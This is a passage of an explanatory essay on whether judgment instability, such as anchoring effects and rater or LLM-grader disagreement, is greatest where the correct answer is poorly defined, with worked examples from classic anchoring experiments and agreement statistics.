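# Does judgment instability concentrate where the ground truth is poorly defined?

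## The question, the terms and how instability is measured

Judgment instability means that judgments of the same case differ when only the occasion, the judge or some irrelevant detail has changed. A doctor may read the same scan differently on Monday and on Friday. Two teachers may give the same essay different marks, and a shopper may offer more for a bottle of wine after writing down a high number. A language model may change its answer when a question is reworded or its options are reordered. A context effect is any influence on a judgment from surroundings that are irrelevant to the case.

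The hypothesis is that these changes are largest where no clear standard fixes the right answer. It is appealing because someone scoring an essay for "depth" has much less to guide them than someone adding 17 and 25, who can use arithmetic. An irrelevant number or the previous essay in the pile could therefore affect the essay score more easily than the sum.

The question matters to anyone who relies on graders, as AI developers now do heavily. A model grader is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) describe such grading as a common way to evaluate safety in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They tested six model graders without reference answers, because people often use them that way. Safety grading usually lacks a reference standard, an agreed way to find the right answer.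 If instability does concentrate where the ground truth is poorly defined, grades are least stable where nobody can check them, and sharper definitions should help. If it doesn't, an answer key protects against instability less than one would expect, and effort spent on definitions might do more good elsewhere.

Some evidence points towards the hypothesis. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on texts from 14 studies, using a coefficient on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the seven studies where human coders agreed more with each other, their average was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with the humans at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. So these models agreed less with humans on the tasks where humans agreed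 less with each other. But coders can disagree because the texts are hard, because the concept is vague or because they use the categories differently, and these averages do not separate those causes.

### The Mississippi example

Anchoring is the easiest context effect to quantify. An anchor is a number that a person sees before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked students in Berkeley to estimate several quantities, including the length of the Mississippi River. One group first had to say whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and another group was asked the same about 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles in the first group and 1,500 miles in the second. A calibration group, which saw no anchor, gave a median of 800 miles.

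Jacowitz and Kahneman also took the anchors from the calibration group, setting the low one at the 15th percentile of the unanchored estimates and the high one at the 85th. Roughly 70% of those estimates therefore fell between 70 and 2,000 miles, which shows that the students had very little idea how long the river is.

The anchoring index divides the difference between the two median estimates by the difference between the two anchors:

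$$\frac{1500 - 300}{2000 - 70} = \frac{1200}{1930} \approx 0.62$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. We can also use the calibration median of 800 miles to measure the effect of each anchor separately. The low anchor of 70 miles lowered the median estimate by 500 of the 730 miles between 800 and 70, or 0.68 of the way. The high anchor of 2,000 miles raised it by 700 of the 1,200 miles between 800 and 2,000, or 0.58 of the way.

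The index has no units, so results in miles, percentages and months in prison can be compared. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe probably the best-known demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked for the percentage of African nations in the United Nations after a wheel of fortune had apparently landed on 10 or 65. The average estimates were 25 and 45, which gives an index of 20/55, or 0.36. Mussweiler and colleagues also report that experienced trial judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12. That gives an index of almost 8/22, again about 0.36. The first question can be answered from a membership list, while sentencing calls for discretion. Two experiments with different people and different anchors don't settle the question, but the match doesn't fit a simple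 version of the hypothesis, which would predict a higher index for sentencing.

The river example also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the river's length is well defined. The National Park Service's *Mississippi River Facts* lists three official figures, 2,300, 2,320 and 2,350 miles, which differ with the year and the method of measurement. They span 50 miles, or about 2%, whereas the anchors moved the median estimate by 1,200 miles, 24 times as much. The students' susceptibility to the anchor therefore did not come from doubt about what "the length of the Mississippi" means.

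The size of the anchoring effect also varies among questions with well-defined answers. In the same experiment, students estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York with anchors of 1,500 and 6,000 miles. Their median estimates were 2,600 and 4,000 miles, which gives an anchoring index of 0.31. For the number of babies born each day in the United States, anchors of 100 and 50,000 produced medians of 1,000 and 40,000, an index of 0.78. The most likely reason for the difference is that students knew something about the distance and almost nothing about the births. Why ignorance would strengthen anchoring is a question for theories of anchoring.

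### Four meanings of "poorly defined"

"Poorly defined ground truth" can therefore mean at least four things, and an experiment on one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

An unknown fact is a quantity with a definite true value that the judge does not know, such as the length of the Mississippi or the number of sweets in a jar. The ground truth is well defined, and the judge could find it by looking it up or counting.

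When a criterion is disputed, looking harder does not resolve the disagreement. Two teachers can read two essays with care, agree on every fact about them and still differ over which is better written, because "well written" leaves open how much style should weigh against argument. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, uses "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the thing measured, and notes that it sets a practical minimum on the uncertainty of any measurement of that thing. That minimum is a few dozen miles for the length of the Mississippi, but may take up much of the scale for the merit of an essay. McHugh, writing on agreement between raters in medicine, notes that data collectors will hardly differ over whether a sepsis patient survived, but will find it much harder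 to agree on how intense the redness around a wound is.

A matter of preference, such as what someone would pay for a mug, has no correct value apart from the judge's own wishes. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, distinguish anchoring experiments on facts, where participants try to retrieve a right answer, from experiments on prices, where they need only consider what they want. A buyer's judgment is still unstable if they offer $4 for the mug after seeing a low number but would have offered $9 after seeing a high one.

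Finally, a response scale is unfixed when the judge has no settled way to apply its units. Two managers may agree that an employee did superb work but not on whether that means a bonus of $500 or $5,000. In the classic study, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), people eligible for jury service considered personal injury cases. Some rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment on a scale from 0 to 6, while others set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries of twelve by drawing responses at random and taking the median. Across 28 versions of the cases, the verdicts of independent sets of juries correlated at 0.89 on the punishment scale and at only 0.42 in dollars. The dollar scale has a zero but no top, and no agreed case shows what a given sum expresses, so one person may choose $10,000 and another $200,000 to express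 the same indignation. This is strong evidence that the scale alone can make judgments erratic, but it concerns disagreement between juries. Greater disagreement on a scale doesn't necessarily mean that an anchor will move people's answers further on it.

Real tasks mix these meanings. A grader who scores a chatbot's answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10 may not know whether its advice would work (an unknown fact), be unsure whether offensive but useless text counts as harmful (a disputed criterion) and have no fixed idea of what separates a 6 from a 7. So the hypothesis needs a separate test under each meaning.

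| Meaning | Would support the hypothesis | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | Irrelevant changes move estimates of unfamiliar quantities more than estimates of familiar ones | Well-informed judges move as far as ignorant ones |
| Disputed criterion | Judges who know the case equally well move more on a vague quality than on a sharp one, and a tighter definition shrinks the movement | Vague and sharp qualities move equally, and a tighter definition changes nothing |
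| Matter of preference | Anchors move prices people would pay more than estimates of facts about which they are equally unsure | Anchors move prices no more than such estimates, or less |
| Unfixed response scale | The same judges, on the same cases, become steadier once examples fix points on the scale | Fixed points make no difference |

Support for the hypothesis is easiest to find, and easiest to misread, when "poorly defined" is taken to mean "unknown fact". If anchors do move people most on obscure quantities, that would show that ignorance increases instability. But the standard for a correct answer is clear in such cases, so the result would not imply that judgments of essays or AI safety, where the standard itself may be unclear, are especially unstable. The most informative experiments keep the cases and the judges the same and change only the definition or the scale. Comparisons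 between whole tasks are much more common, but they nearly always change the judges' knowledge as well.

### Measures of agreement

The anchoring index needs numerical answers and two anchors, so it does not suit a grader that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The simplest alternative is to count matching answers. Repeat agreement is the share of cases on which one judge gives the same answer twice, where the second presentation is either an exact repeat or includes an irrelevant change, such as a paraphrase or a translation. Agreement between judges is the share of cases on which two different judges give the same answer. Repeat agreement can be high while agreement between judges is low, because two graders may each be consistent but apply different ideas of safety.

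Raw counts flatter the judges, because some matches happen by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label the same ten items 0 or 1. Sorted by their answers, the ten items fall out like this:

| | Owen: 0 | Owen: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meg: 0** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Meg: 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
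| **Total** | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They match on six items out of ten, which sounds tolerable. But Meg says 0 eight times in ten and Owen six times in ten, so if both had labelled at random at those rates they would have matched on 0 with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and on 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Chance alone yields 0.56. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in the 1960s, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieve:

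$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.09$$

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all the labels pooled together, regardless of who gave them. Together, Meg and Owen gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from these twenty differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. On either measure, Meg and Owen agree only slightly more often than chance would predict.

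Alpha is the more flexible of the two because it handles any number of judges and missing answers, and on a numerical scale it can count a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and values from 1 to 5, alpha is 0.743 when every mismatch counts the same and 0.849 when mismatches are weighted by the square of the distance between the values. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data, so these data would pass only with the second weighting.

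Correcting for chance can change an agreement score considerably. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that human judges agreed 82.7% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.478. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a larger gap when they translated chatbot advice on regulated subjects into five other languages. The grader Command-A's safety verdicts had an overlap of 98.67% across languages but an alpha of 0.09. Nearly every response received the same label, so alpha depended heavily on the few exceptions, which did not match across languages.

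Chance-corrected measures such as kappa and alpha can be low even when judges seldom differ, if one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Their kappa on that question was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how rare an answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers. This complicates testing the hypothesis, since a task can have a low alpha either because its criterion is vague or because almost every case gets the same label. Comparisons between tasks should therefore report both raw agreement and the corrected figure.

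A reliability figure for single graders understates how steady a panel's verdict is, because individual quirks partly cancel out in the average. In the same paper, the alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, below the usual threshold, but the reliability of the average over a panel was 0.802.

### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is how far repeated judgments, or different judges, agree. A stable judgment can still lack validity, which is how far it measures what it is meant to measure. If every student given the 70-mile anchor had answered 300 miles, and had answered the same a week later, their answers would have been perfectly reliable but about 2,000 miles off. An anchor can also make judgments more accurate. The group given the 2,000-mile anchor guessed 1,500, which was closer to the truth than the 800 guessed by the group given no anchor.

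The gap is just as wide for model graders. GPT-4o-Mini, another grader that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, gave the same safety verdict on the advice in every language. Its overlap was 100%, but a grader could also reach that figure by assigning one label without reading the responses. The table reports no alpha for GPT-4o-Mini, presumably because it gave every response the same label, which makes the disagreement expected by chance zero and leaves alpha undefined.

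Unreliability limits validity when a right answer exists. If two judges choose differently between two options, one of them must be wrong. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* disagreed about which of two answers was better in 27.9% of cases, so if each pair had a truly better answer, they were wrong on average at least about 14% of the time. We can't infer an error rate this way when the criterion is disputed, because two competent judges may differ without either making a mistake.

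## What theories of anchoring predict

All the main theories of anchoring can explain why anchors moved the Berkeley students' estimates of daily births, about which they knew little, further than their estimates of the distance to New York. The theories give different reasons why ignorance matters, so they make different predictions about whether a vague criterion or an unfixed scale would make a well-informed judge just as easy to move.

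### Adjustment that stops too early

The oldest explanation, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), is that people start from a number, adjust it towards what they believe and stop too soon. The starting number can be their own. Tversky and Kahneman gave some high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, so they would have started lower when the small numbers came first.

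Tversky and Kahneman did not specify where adjustment stops. Epley and Gilovich (2006) proposed in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that people adjust until they reach a plausible estimate. Suppose someone considers any length from 1,000 to 3,000 miles plausible for the Mississippi. They would stop at 1,000 if they started from 70 miles, and at 3,000 if they started from 6,000. The answers differ by the full width of the plausible range, 2,000 miles, and the anchors differ by 5,930, so the anchoring index is 0.34. Someone whose range runs only from 2,200 to 2,500 miles would give answers 300 miles apart, for an index of 0.05.

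So the size of the effect depends on how wide a range of answers the judge would accept, whatever the reason. A teacher who thinks any mark from 60 to 75 would be fair for an essay is in much the same position as a student with only a rough idea of the river's length. This supports the hypothesis for disputed criteria, but only for judges who recognise that several answers are defensible. A teacher who is sure the essay deserves 68 has a narrow range, even if colleagues disagree widely.

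The stopping rule has trouble explaining why anchors that are already plausible affect estimates. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment in which listing prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced valuations of a house whose real listing price was $74,900. All of these prices were believable, so the rule predicts no adjustment from them. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe another difficulty. Only 15% of Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group gave estimates below the low anchors, but a much larger share of the students asked to compare the quantity with those anchors answered "lower". The anchor had influenced these students before they had given any estimate to adjust.

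The most direct recent test concerns time. If people adjust in steps, those who have less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, put this into a formula. Let *d* be the length of a step, *p* the pause between steps and *n* the number of steps a person takes before stopping. After time *t*, the distance from the anchor is

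$$\text{adjustment}(t) = \begin{cases} \lfloor t/p \rfloor \cdot d & \text{if } t < n \cdot p \\ n \cdot d & \text{if } t \ge n \cdot p \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. Someone who starts from 70 miles and takes a 100-mile step every two seconds, up to seven steps, has reached 270 miles after five seconds and stops at 770 after fourteen. A deadline of five seconds should therefore produce much stronger anchoring.

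Röseler and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, about half of them with a limit of roughly two minutes for the whole list. Estimates after high anchors exceeded estimates after low anchors by 1,629 km with the limit and by 1,507 km without it, and chance could easily produce that 122 km difference. In another study, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment, some of them within seven seconds. The anchors had a large effect, which the deadline did not detectably change. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

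The other two studies are weaker evidence because they did not produce ordinary anchoring. When 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, high anchors lowered their estimates. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter, the anchors had no detectable effect. Without ordinary anchoring, it is hard to show that time pressure strengthens it. People might also adjust in less than a second, or take their steps faster when hurried. Röseler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that one-directional adjustment should be abandoned, and suggest that people may instead move away from the anchor and then partly back. I think that's fair for the stepping process, but no study in the set varied how wide a range of answers people found plausible, which is the part of the theory that matters most for missing standards.

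Earlier support for the theory has not replicated well either. In an atlas of replications, FORRT's entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed attempt to repeat Epley and Gilovich's work and one with mixed results.

### Facts that fit the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler call their own theory selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people imagine that it is 3,000 miles long and look for facts that fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the anchor is 200 miles, they may think only of the length of Louisiana. When the experimenter then asks for an estimate, those facts come to mind first and pull the answer towards the anchor.

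The theory implies that an anchor affects estimates through the facts it brings to mind, so the same number should have less effect when those facts don't bear on the next question. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students to compare a dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral with a high or low number. Some then estimated the same dimension, and others a different one, such as width after height. Estimates after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same and by only 0.24 when it changed. The exact sizes are very uncertain because each condition had eight students, but if the anchors worked simply by being in people's heads, they should have moved both estimates equally.

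In this theory, knowledge can either reduce anchoring or increase it. Someone who knows the exact length of the river, or believes they do, can report it and ignore the anchor. But partial knowledge gives people more facts for the anchor to bring to mind. Chapman and Johnson, who hold a closely related theory, give the example of a bus trip. A low price may bring to mind hard seats and diesel fumes, while a high one suggests a tour bus with reclining seats and a bar. They predicted and found that people showed more anchoring after listing features of the thing they were judging. They also found that asking people to think of features unlike the anchor reduced the effect, but asking for features like it changed nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of those.

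This makes selective accessibility the theory most favourable to the hypothesis where criteria are disputed. An essay contains evidence for both a high mark and a low one, and a careful reader notices more of each. If no agreed rule weighs style against argument, whichever evidence comes to mind first can decide the mark. Someone who knows almost nothing about a quantity would accept a very wide range of answers, but they have few facts for the anchor to select, so this mechanism should affect them less.

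The evidence for the theory is now contested. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified and cite failures to replicate one of its key results. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defends it with eye-tracking data from 97 students. Students who saw an anchor moved their eyes more often and further across product reviews and pictures, and spent less time on the relevant areas, than students who saw none. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a search for information that fits the anchor. But these students may have needed less time because they had already compared the same display with a number.

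### A distorted scale

Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed that an anchor can change the number people give without changing what they believe. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, explains the idea using the height of the Eiffel Tower. After someone has thought about 800 metres, smaller numbers of metres seem smaller than before. Their impression of the tower's height is the same, but they need a larger number to express it. A low anchor has the opposite effect.

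Some findings fit this theory better than they fit the others. People who have just estimated the weight of a raccoon estimate a different weight for a giraffe than people who have not, although knowing about raccoons is little help in judging giraffes. Comparing a number with the price of a GPS device shifts the estimated price of a camera about as much as comparing it with the price of the camera itself. Selective accessibility does not easily explain either result, because the facts that come to mind are about a different object.

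When people lack a standard for choosing a number, the theory predicts that instability comes from the response scale. An irrelevant sum should have a large effect on punitive damages in dollars, even if the juror is certain how badly the defendant behaved. Examples that fix points on the dollar scale should then make awards steadier without teaching the juror anything about the case. A sharper definition of misconduct would not help, because the instability doesn't come from the juror's view of the misconduct.

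Bahník tested another consequence, that a new number on the same scale should override the distortion caused by an old one. Each of 512 participants compared the sizes of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres. After all thirteen comparisons, they estimated the size of each object in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Raising an anchor from 1 to 1,000 metres still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, an anchoring index of 0.23. The anchor for the preceding object had no clear effect.

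That is strong evidence that anchoring can occur when the scale is no longer distorted. It doesn't entirely rule out the scale distortion theory, because participants might have recalled an anchor when they reached the object. Bahník also accepts that scale distortion is a good explanation for effects like the one with the raccoon.

### Values made on the spot

Bahník credits Slovic (1995), among others, with the view that people often have no stable preferences and construct them when asked. A shopper who has never thought about what a particular mug is worth has to put together a price from whatever comes to mind, which may include a number they have just seen.

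On the view that people construct answers they don't already have, the effect of an anchor should depend on whether the judge has an answer ready, rather than on whether a right answer exists. Anchors need not move preferences more than facts, because a true value can't pull the answer back if the judge can't recall it. Chapman and Johnson apply the idea of construction to beliefs as well as values, and describe an example in which people add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then estimate the year in which Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The estimates follow the phone numbers, although the defeat has a date, 451. Conversely, someone who buys the same coffee every week can report a familiar price without constructing one.

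One result from Yu and colleagues fits that reading. Their students estimated the prices of everyday products, and anchors significantly moved every estimate except the one for toilet tissue, which averaged 24 after the low anchor and 28 after the high one. Yu and colleagues suspect that the students knew what toilet tissue costs. One product can't establish the point, and a non-significant difference doesn't mean the anchor had no effect.

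Constructed preference also has to be combined with another theory, because it explains why an answer is open to influence but not how a number influences it. The number could bring features of the mug to mind, as in selective accessibility, or change how large $10 feels. People may also remember a value once they have constructed it. Bahník cites studies in which anchoring effects lasted a week for questions of fact and eight weeks for valuations of goods. Someone who gives the same price eight weeks later would pass a test of repeat agreement, even if the price originally came from an irrelevant number.

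### Weighing the anchor against one's own belief

The accounts so far describe mental processes. We can also leave the process open and ask how much weight people give the anchor. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) lists averaging among the ways people might combine an anchor with their own answer. A precision-weighted model takes its rule for the average from how statisticians combine two measurements, giving more weight to the more precise one.

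Let *m* be the centre of the judge's own belief and *s* its spread, measured as a standard deviation. Let *A* be the anchor, and *a* the spread that the judge implicitly assigns to it, as if it were a rough measurement of the same quantity. Precision is one divided by the squared spread, and the anchor's weight is its share of the total precision:

$$w = \frac{1/a^2}{1/s^2 + 1/a^2} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2}$$

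$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\,m + w\,A$$

Suppose a judge's own belief is centred on 100 and the judge sees an anchor of 200, with *a* = 60. If the judge is fairly sure, with *s* = 10, the weight is 100/3,700, or 0.027, and the estimate is about 103. If *s* = 40, the weight is 1,600/5,200, or 0.31, and the estimate rises to about 131. The anchor and the centre of the belief are the same in both cases, so the larger shift comes only from the judge's greater uncertainty.

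The anchoring index equals the weight *w*, because the estimates of two judges with the same belief who see different anchors will differ by *w* times the distance between the anchors. The index of 0.31 for the distance to New York implies that the students' own spread was about two thirds of the spread they assigned to the anchor. For births, the index of 0.78 implies that their own spread was nearly twice the spread they assigned to the anchor.

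The formula includes neither the true value nor a term for whether one exists. How far a judge moves toward the anchor depends only on the anchor's credibility and the judge's own uncertainty. If the right answer in the example were 300, the judge with *s* = 10 would be badly wrong but would still move only from 100 to 103, even though the anchor pointed in the right direction. Confident errors like this are common. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside the ranges that people had given as 98% certain. A judge who is unsure of a well-defined fact, such as the length of a river, should move a long way.

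Under this model, disputed criteria need not cause much anchoring. Suppose one teacher thinks an essay deserves 60 and another thinks it deserves 80, each with a spread of 3 marks. Both see an anchor of 90 and give it a spread of 12. The anchor's weight is 9/153, or about 0.06, so they move to roughly 62 and 81. Neither moves by more than 2 marks, and they still disagree by almost 19. High disagreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that each judge is easy to sway. A vague criterion increases anchoring only if it makes the individual judge less sure.

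The model has two problems. First, the formula has to describe what people do, not what they ought to do. A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information, so a rational judge should assign it an unlimited spread and give it no weight. The index of 0.36 for African nations in the United Nations implies that people gave the number a spread only about a third wider than that of their own belief. Second, the formula fails for absurd anchors if *a* stays fixed. In the example with *s* = 40, an anchor of 2,000 would produce an estimate of about 685. Strack and Mussweiler found nothing like that when they compared plausible anchors, about one standard deviation from the average answer, with implausible ones that were mostly more than ten away. The implausible anchors had only about two and a half times the effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. People must give less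 weight to numbers they find incredible, and the formula doesn't determine how much less.

### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Anchoring should be strongest when | Evidence against it would be that |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The judge would accept a wide range of answers | More time to adjust does not weaken anchoring |
| Selective accessibility | The judge can recall many facts that point both ways | Listing facts about the case does not strengthen anchoring |
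| Scale distortion | The judge has no fixed points on the response scale | Anchors still work after other numbers on the same scale |
| Constructed preference | The judge has no stored answer | Anchors move familiar and unfamiliar prices equally |
| Precision-weighted model | The judge is unsure and finds the anchor credible | Equally unsure judges move further on vague questions than on sharp ones, with equally credible anchors |

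Pooled data on what strengthens or weakens anchoring can help choose between these accounts. The most useful experiment for testing the hypothesis itself would match judges' confidence on a vague question and a sharp one before showing them an anchor. The precision-weighted model predicts that the anchor will move both answers equally. Selective accessibility allows more movement on the vague question, provided that question offers more evidence on both sides. Researchers could make the same comparison with a language model if they can measure its confidence before showing it the anchor.

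## Laboratory experiments on facts and preferences

None of the classic laboratory experiments tests the hypothesis directly, because none compares vague and sharp questions on which people are equally confident. But several compare people who know more with people who know less, on questions with equally definite answers. Others ask people for prices, which are matters of preference. If people are easier to sway when there is no right answer, anchors should affect those prices more than estimates of facts.

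### Knowledge of the answer

Wilson and colleagues staged a mock quiz show with 116 students at the University of Virginia. Students in the anchoring groups drew a slip of paper from a bag that supposedly held a wide range of numbers, but every slip they drew read 1,930. Some compared this number with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of doctors in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time. Drawing 1,930 raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the subject, including those who had compared it only with the number of doctors. It did not raise the estimates of students who said they knew more, and their estimates were fairly accurate.

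But the students rated their own knowledge after giving their estimates. Someone who had just answered 600 may have realised that this was a wild guess and chosen a low rating. Anchoring would then have caused the low rating, rather than the reverse.

In a second study, Wilson and colleagues gave students an identification number close to 1,930 and later asked how many doctors the phone book listed. Of these students, 79% said the number had not affected their answer. Their average estimate was 322, against 221 in a group without a number. So we can't find out by asking people whether an anchor has affected their answers.

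Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, provide better evidence that knowledge reduces anchoring. In one of their four studies, people from the United States and India answered questions about both countries, and each group tended to anchor less on questions about its own. A difference in how suggestible the groups were, or in how hard the two sets of questions were, would not by itself explain this pattern. In another study, participants anchored less after the researchers gave them information about the topic. This is evidence that knowledge causes the reduction, because the researchers changed what people knew instead of relying on existing differences in knowledge.

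Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Numeric judgments under uncertainty*, also found that people anchored more when they knew less, apparently because the anchors seemed more plausible. Even minimal knowledge made a difference, as participants who believed that "Xiang Long" was a person's name anchored less than participants who had no idea what kind of thing it was. Knowing that something is a person rules out many numbers, such as an age of 900 years or a weight of four tonnes. In the precision-weighted model, knowledge can reduce the anchor's weight by narrowing the judge's own belief and by making a distant anchor less credible.

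Knowing how large such numbers usually are seems to be what reduces anchoring. People who have studied the populations of some African countries anchor less when they estimate the populations of others. People who have seen only a ranking of the countries by size, without figures, show no detectable reduction in anchoring. They may know that Kenya has more people than Gabon but not whether 70 million is a reasonable figure for Kenya.

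Mussweiler and Englich (2003), in *Adapting to the Euro*, used Germany's change of currency to study how anchors affected Germans' price estimates. Before the changeover, anchors had more effect on estimates in euros, which were new to them, than on estimates in marks. Several months later, the reverse was true. One euro was worth about two marks throughout, so anyone who knew a price in one currency could have worked it out in the other. The main change was which currency people were used to seeing on price tags.

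This result is relevant to unfixed response scales as well as to unknown facts. Prices are equally well defined in euros and marks, but an irrelevant number shifted people's judgments more in the currency they were less familiar with. This experiment measured the size of that shift, whereas the experiment on punitive damages measured disagreement between juries.

### Numbers from a moment ago

If knowledge protects people from anchors, it should probably protect them from anchors about their own recent actions. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, had people do something simple and then asked how much of it they had done. Students at Swarthmore College followed an experimenter up 23 stairs and through a door. The experimenter closed the door and asked some students whether they had climbed more or fewer than 11 stairs, and others whether they had climbed more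 or fewer than 35. The students then estimated the number. In similar experiments, people solved sums or paper mazes, or worked through anagrams on cards.

| Task | True number | Anchors | Mean estimate without an anchor | Mean estimates after the low and high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams received | 20 | 10 and 30 | 19.9 | 17.8 and 22.5 | 0.23 |
| Mazes completed | 18 | 9 and 27 | 16.1 | 13.0 and 18.6 | 0.31 |
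| Stairs climbed | 23 | 11 and 35 | 23.2 | 19.9 and 28.0 | 0.34 |
| Sums solved correctly | 22 | 11 and 33 | 15.9 | 16.5 and 29.2 | 0.58 |

The index for the stairs is (28.00 − 19.87)/(35 − 11), or 0.34, which is close to the 0.36 for African nations in the United Nations. For the sums it is (29.17 − 16.46)/(33 − 11), or 0.58, nearly as high as for the length of the Mississippi. Both quantities have exact true values, and the participants had encountered them first-hand.

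Cheek and colleagues also tested directly whether self-knowledge reduces anchoring. Students came to the laboratory in pairs, and a coin flip decided which student would solve 18 mazes while the other watched. Both then estimated how many mazes the solver had completed. Anchors affected solvers and observers about equally, which Cheek and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge offers limited protection against anchoring. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who knew more about German cars were no better at resisting anchors when they estimated car prices.

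But students who had climbed the stairs did not necessarily know how many there were. Without an anchor, the students' estimates averaged 23.2, which is almost exactly right, but the standard deviation was more than 7 stairs, so many students were far off. The people who solved all 22 sums correctly thought, on average, that they had solved about 16. Both groups had plenty of experience with the task but knew little about the number. The maze experiment has the same weakness, because the observers watched every maze and so had much the same chance to notice how many there were. Cheek and colleagues suggest distracting the observers to create a larger difference in knowledge.

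The anchors influenced the students even though an exact count existed, which counts against the idea that a definite truth protects people by itself. The students had just been in a position to make that count but hadn't, so the experiments are consistent with the finding that knowledge reduces anchoring, as long as "knowledge" means having a good idea of the number.

Some participants may have taken the anchors as hints. Someone who has solved an unknown number of sums online could reasonably suspect that a question about 33 reflects the real total. Nearly all of the effect in that experiment came from the high anchor, since the group with the low anchor gave about the same estimates as the group with none. Cheek and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with anchors of −128 and 172, which nobody could take seriously. The estimates averaged 19.7 and 24.1, a difference of 4.4 sums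 instead of 12.7. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they included the 66 people they had excluded for making a mistake in the sums or failing an attention check.

Absurd anchors worked better on the question about stairs. Students asked about −31 or 77 stairs gave average estimates of 25.3 and 34.5, a difference of 9.2 stairs, which is slightly more than the 8.1 produced by the believable anchors. Yet the anchoring index falls from 0.34 to 0.09, because the absurd anchors are 108 stairs apart and the believable ones only 24. Indexes from different experiments are comparable only if the anchors are about equally extreme, which matters a good deal when we compare facts with prices.

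### Prices without a right answer

In the best-known experiment on preferences, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it.

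The students had a reason to answer honestly, because some of them would really buy something. In the researchers' procedure, a buyer names a maximum price, and a random device then sets the actual price. The buyer pays the actual price if it is below the maximum, and otherwise there is no sale. A buyer who names too low a maximum risks missing a bargain, and one who names too high a maximum risks paying more than the product is worth to them.

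Students whose social security digits were in the lowest fifth would pay $16 on average for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth would pay $56. For the average wine, the figures were $8.64 and $27.91. Across the six products, students in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth.

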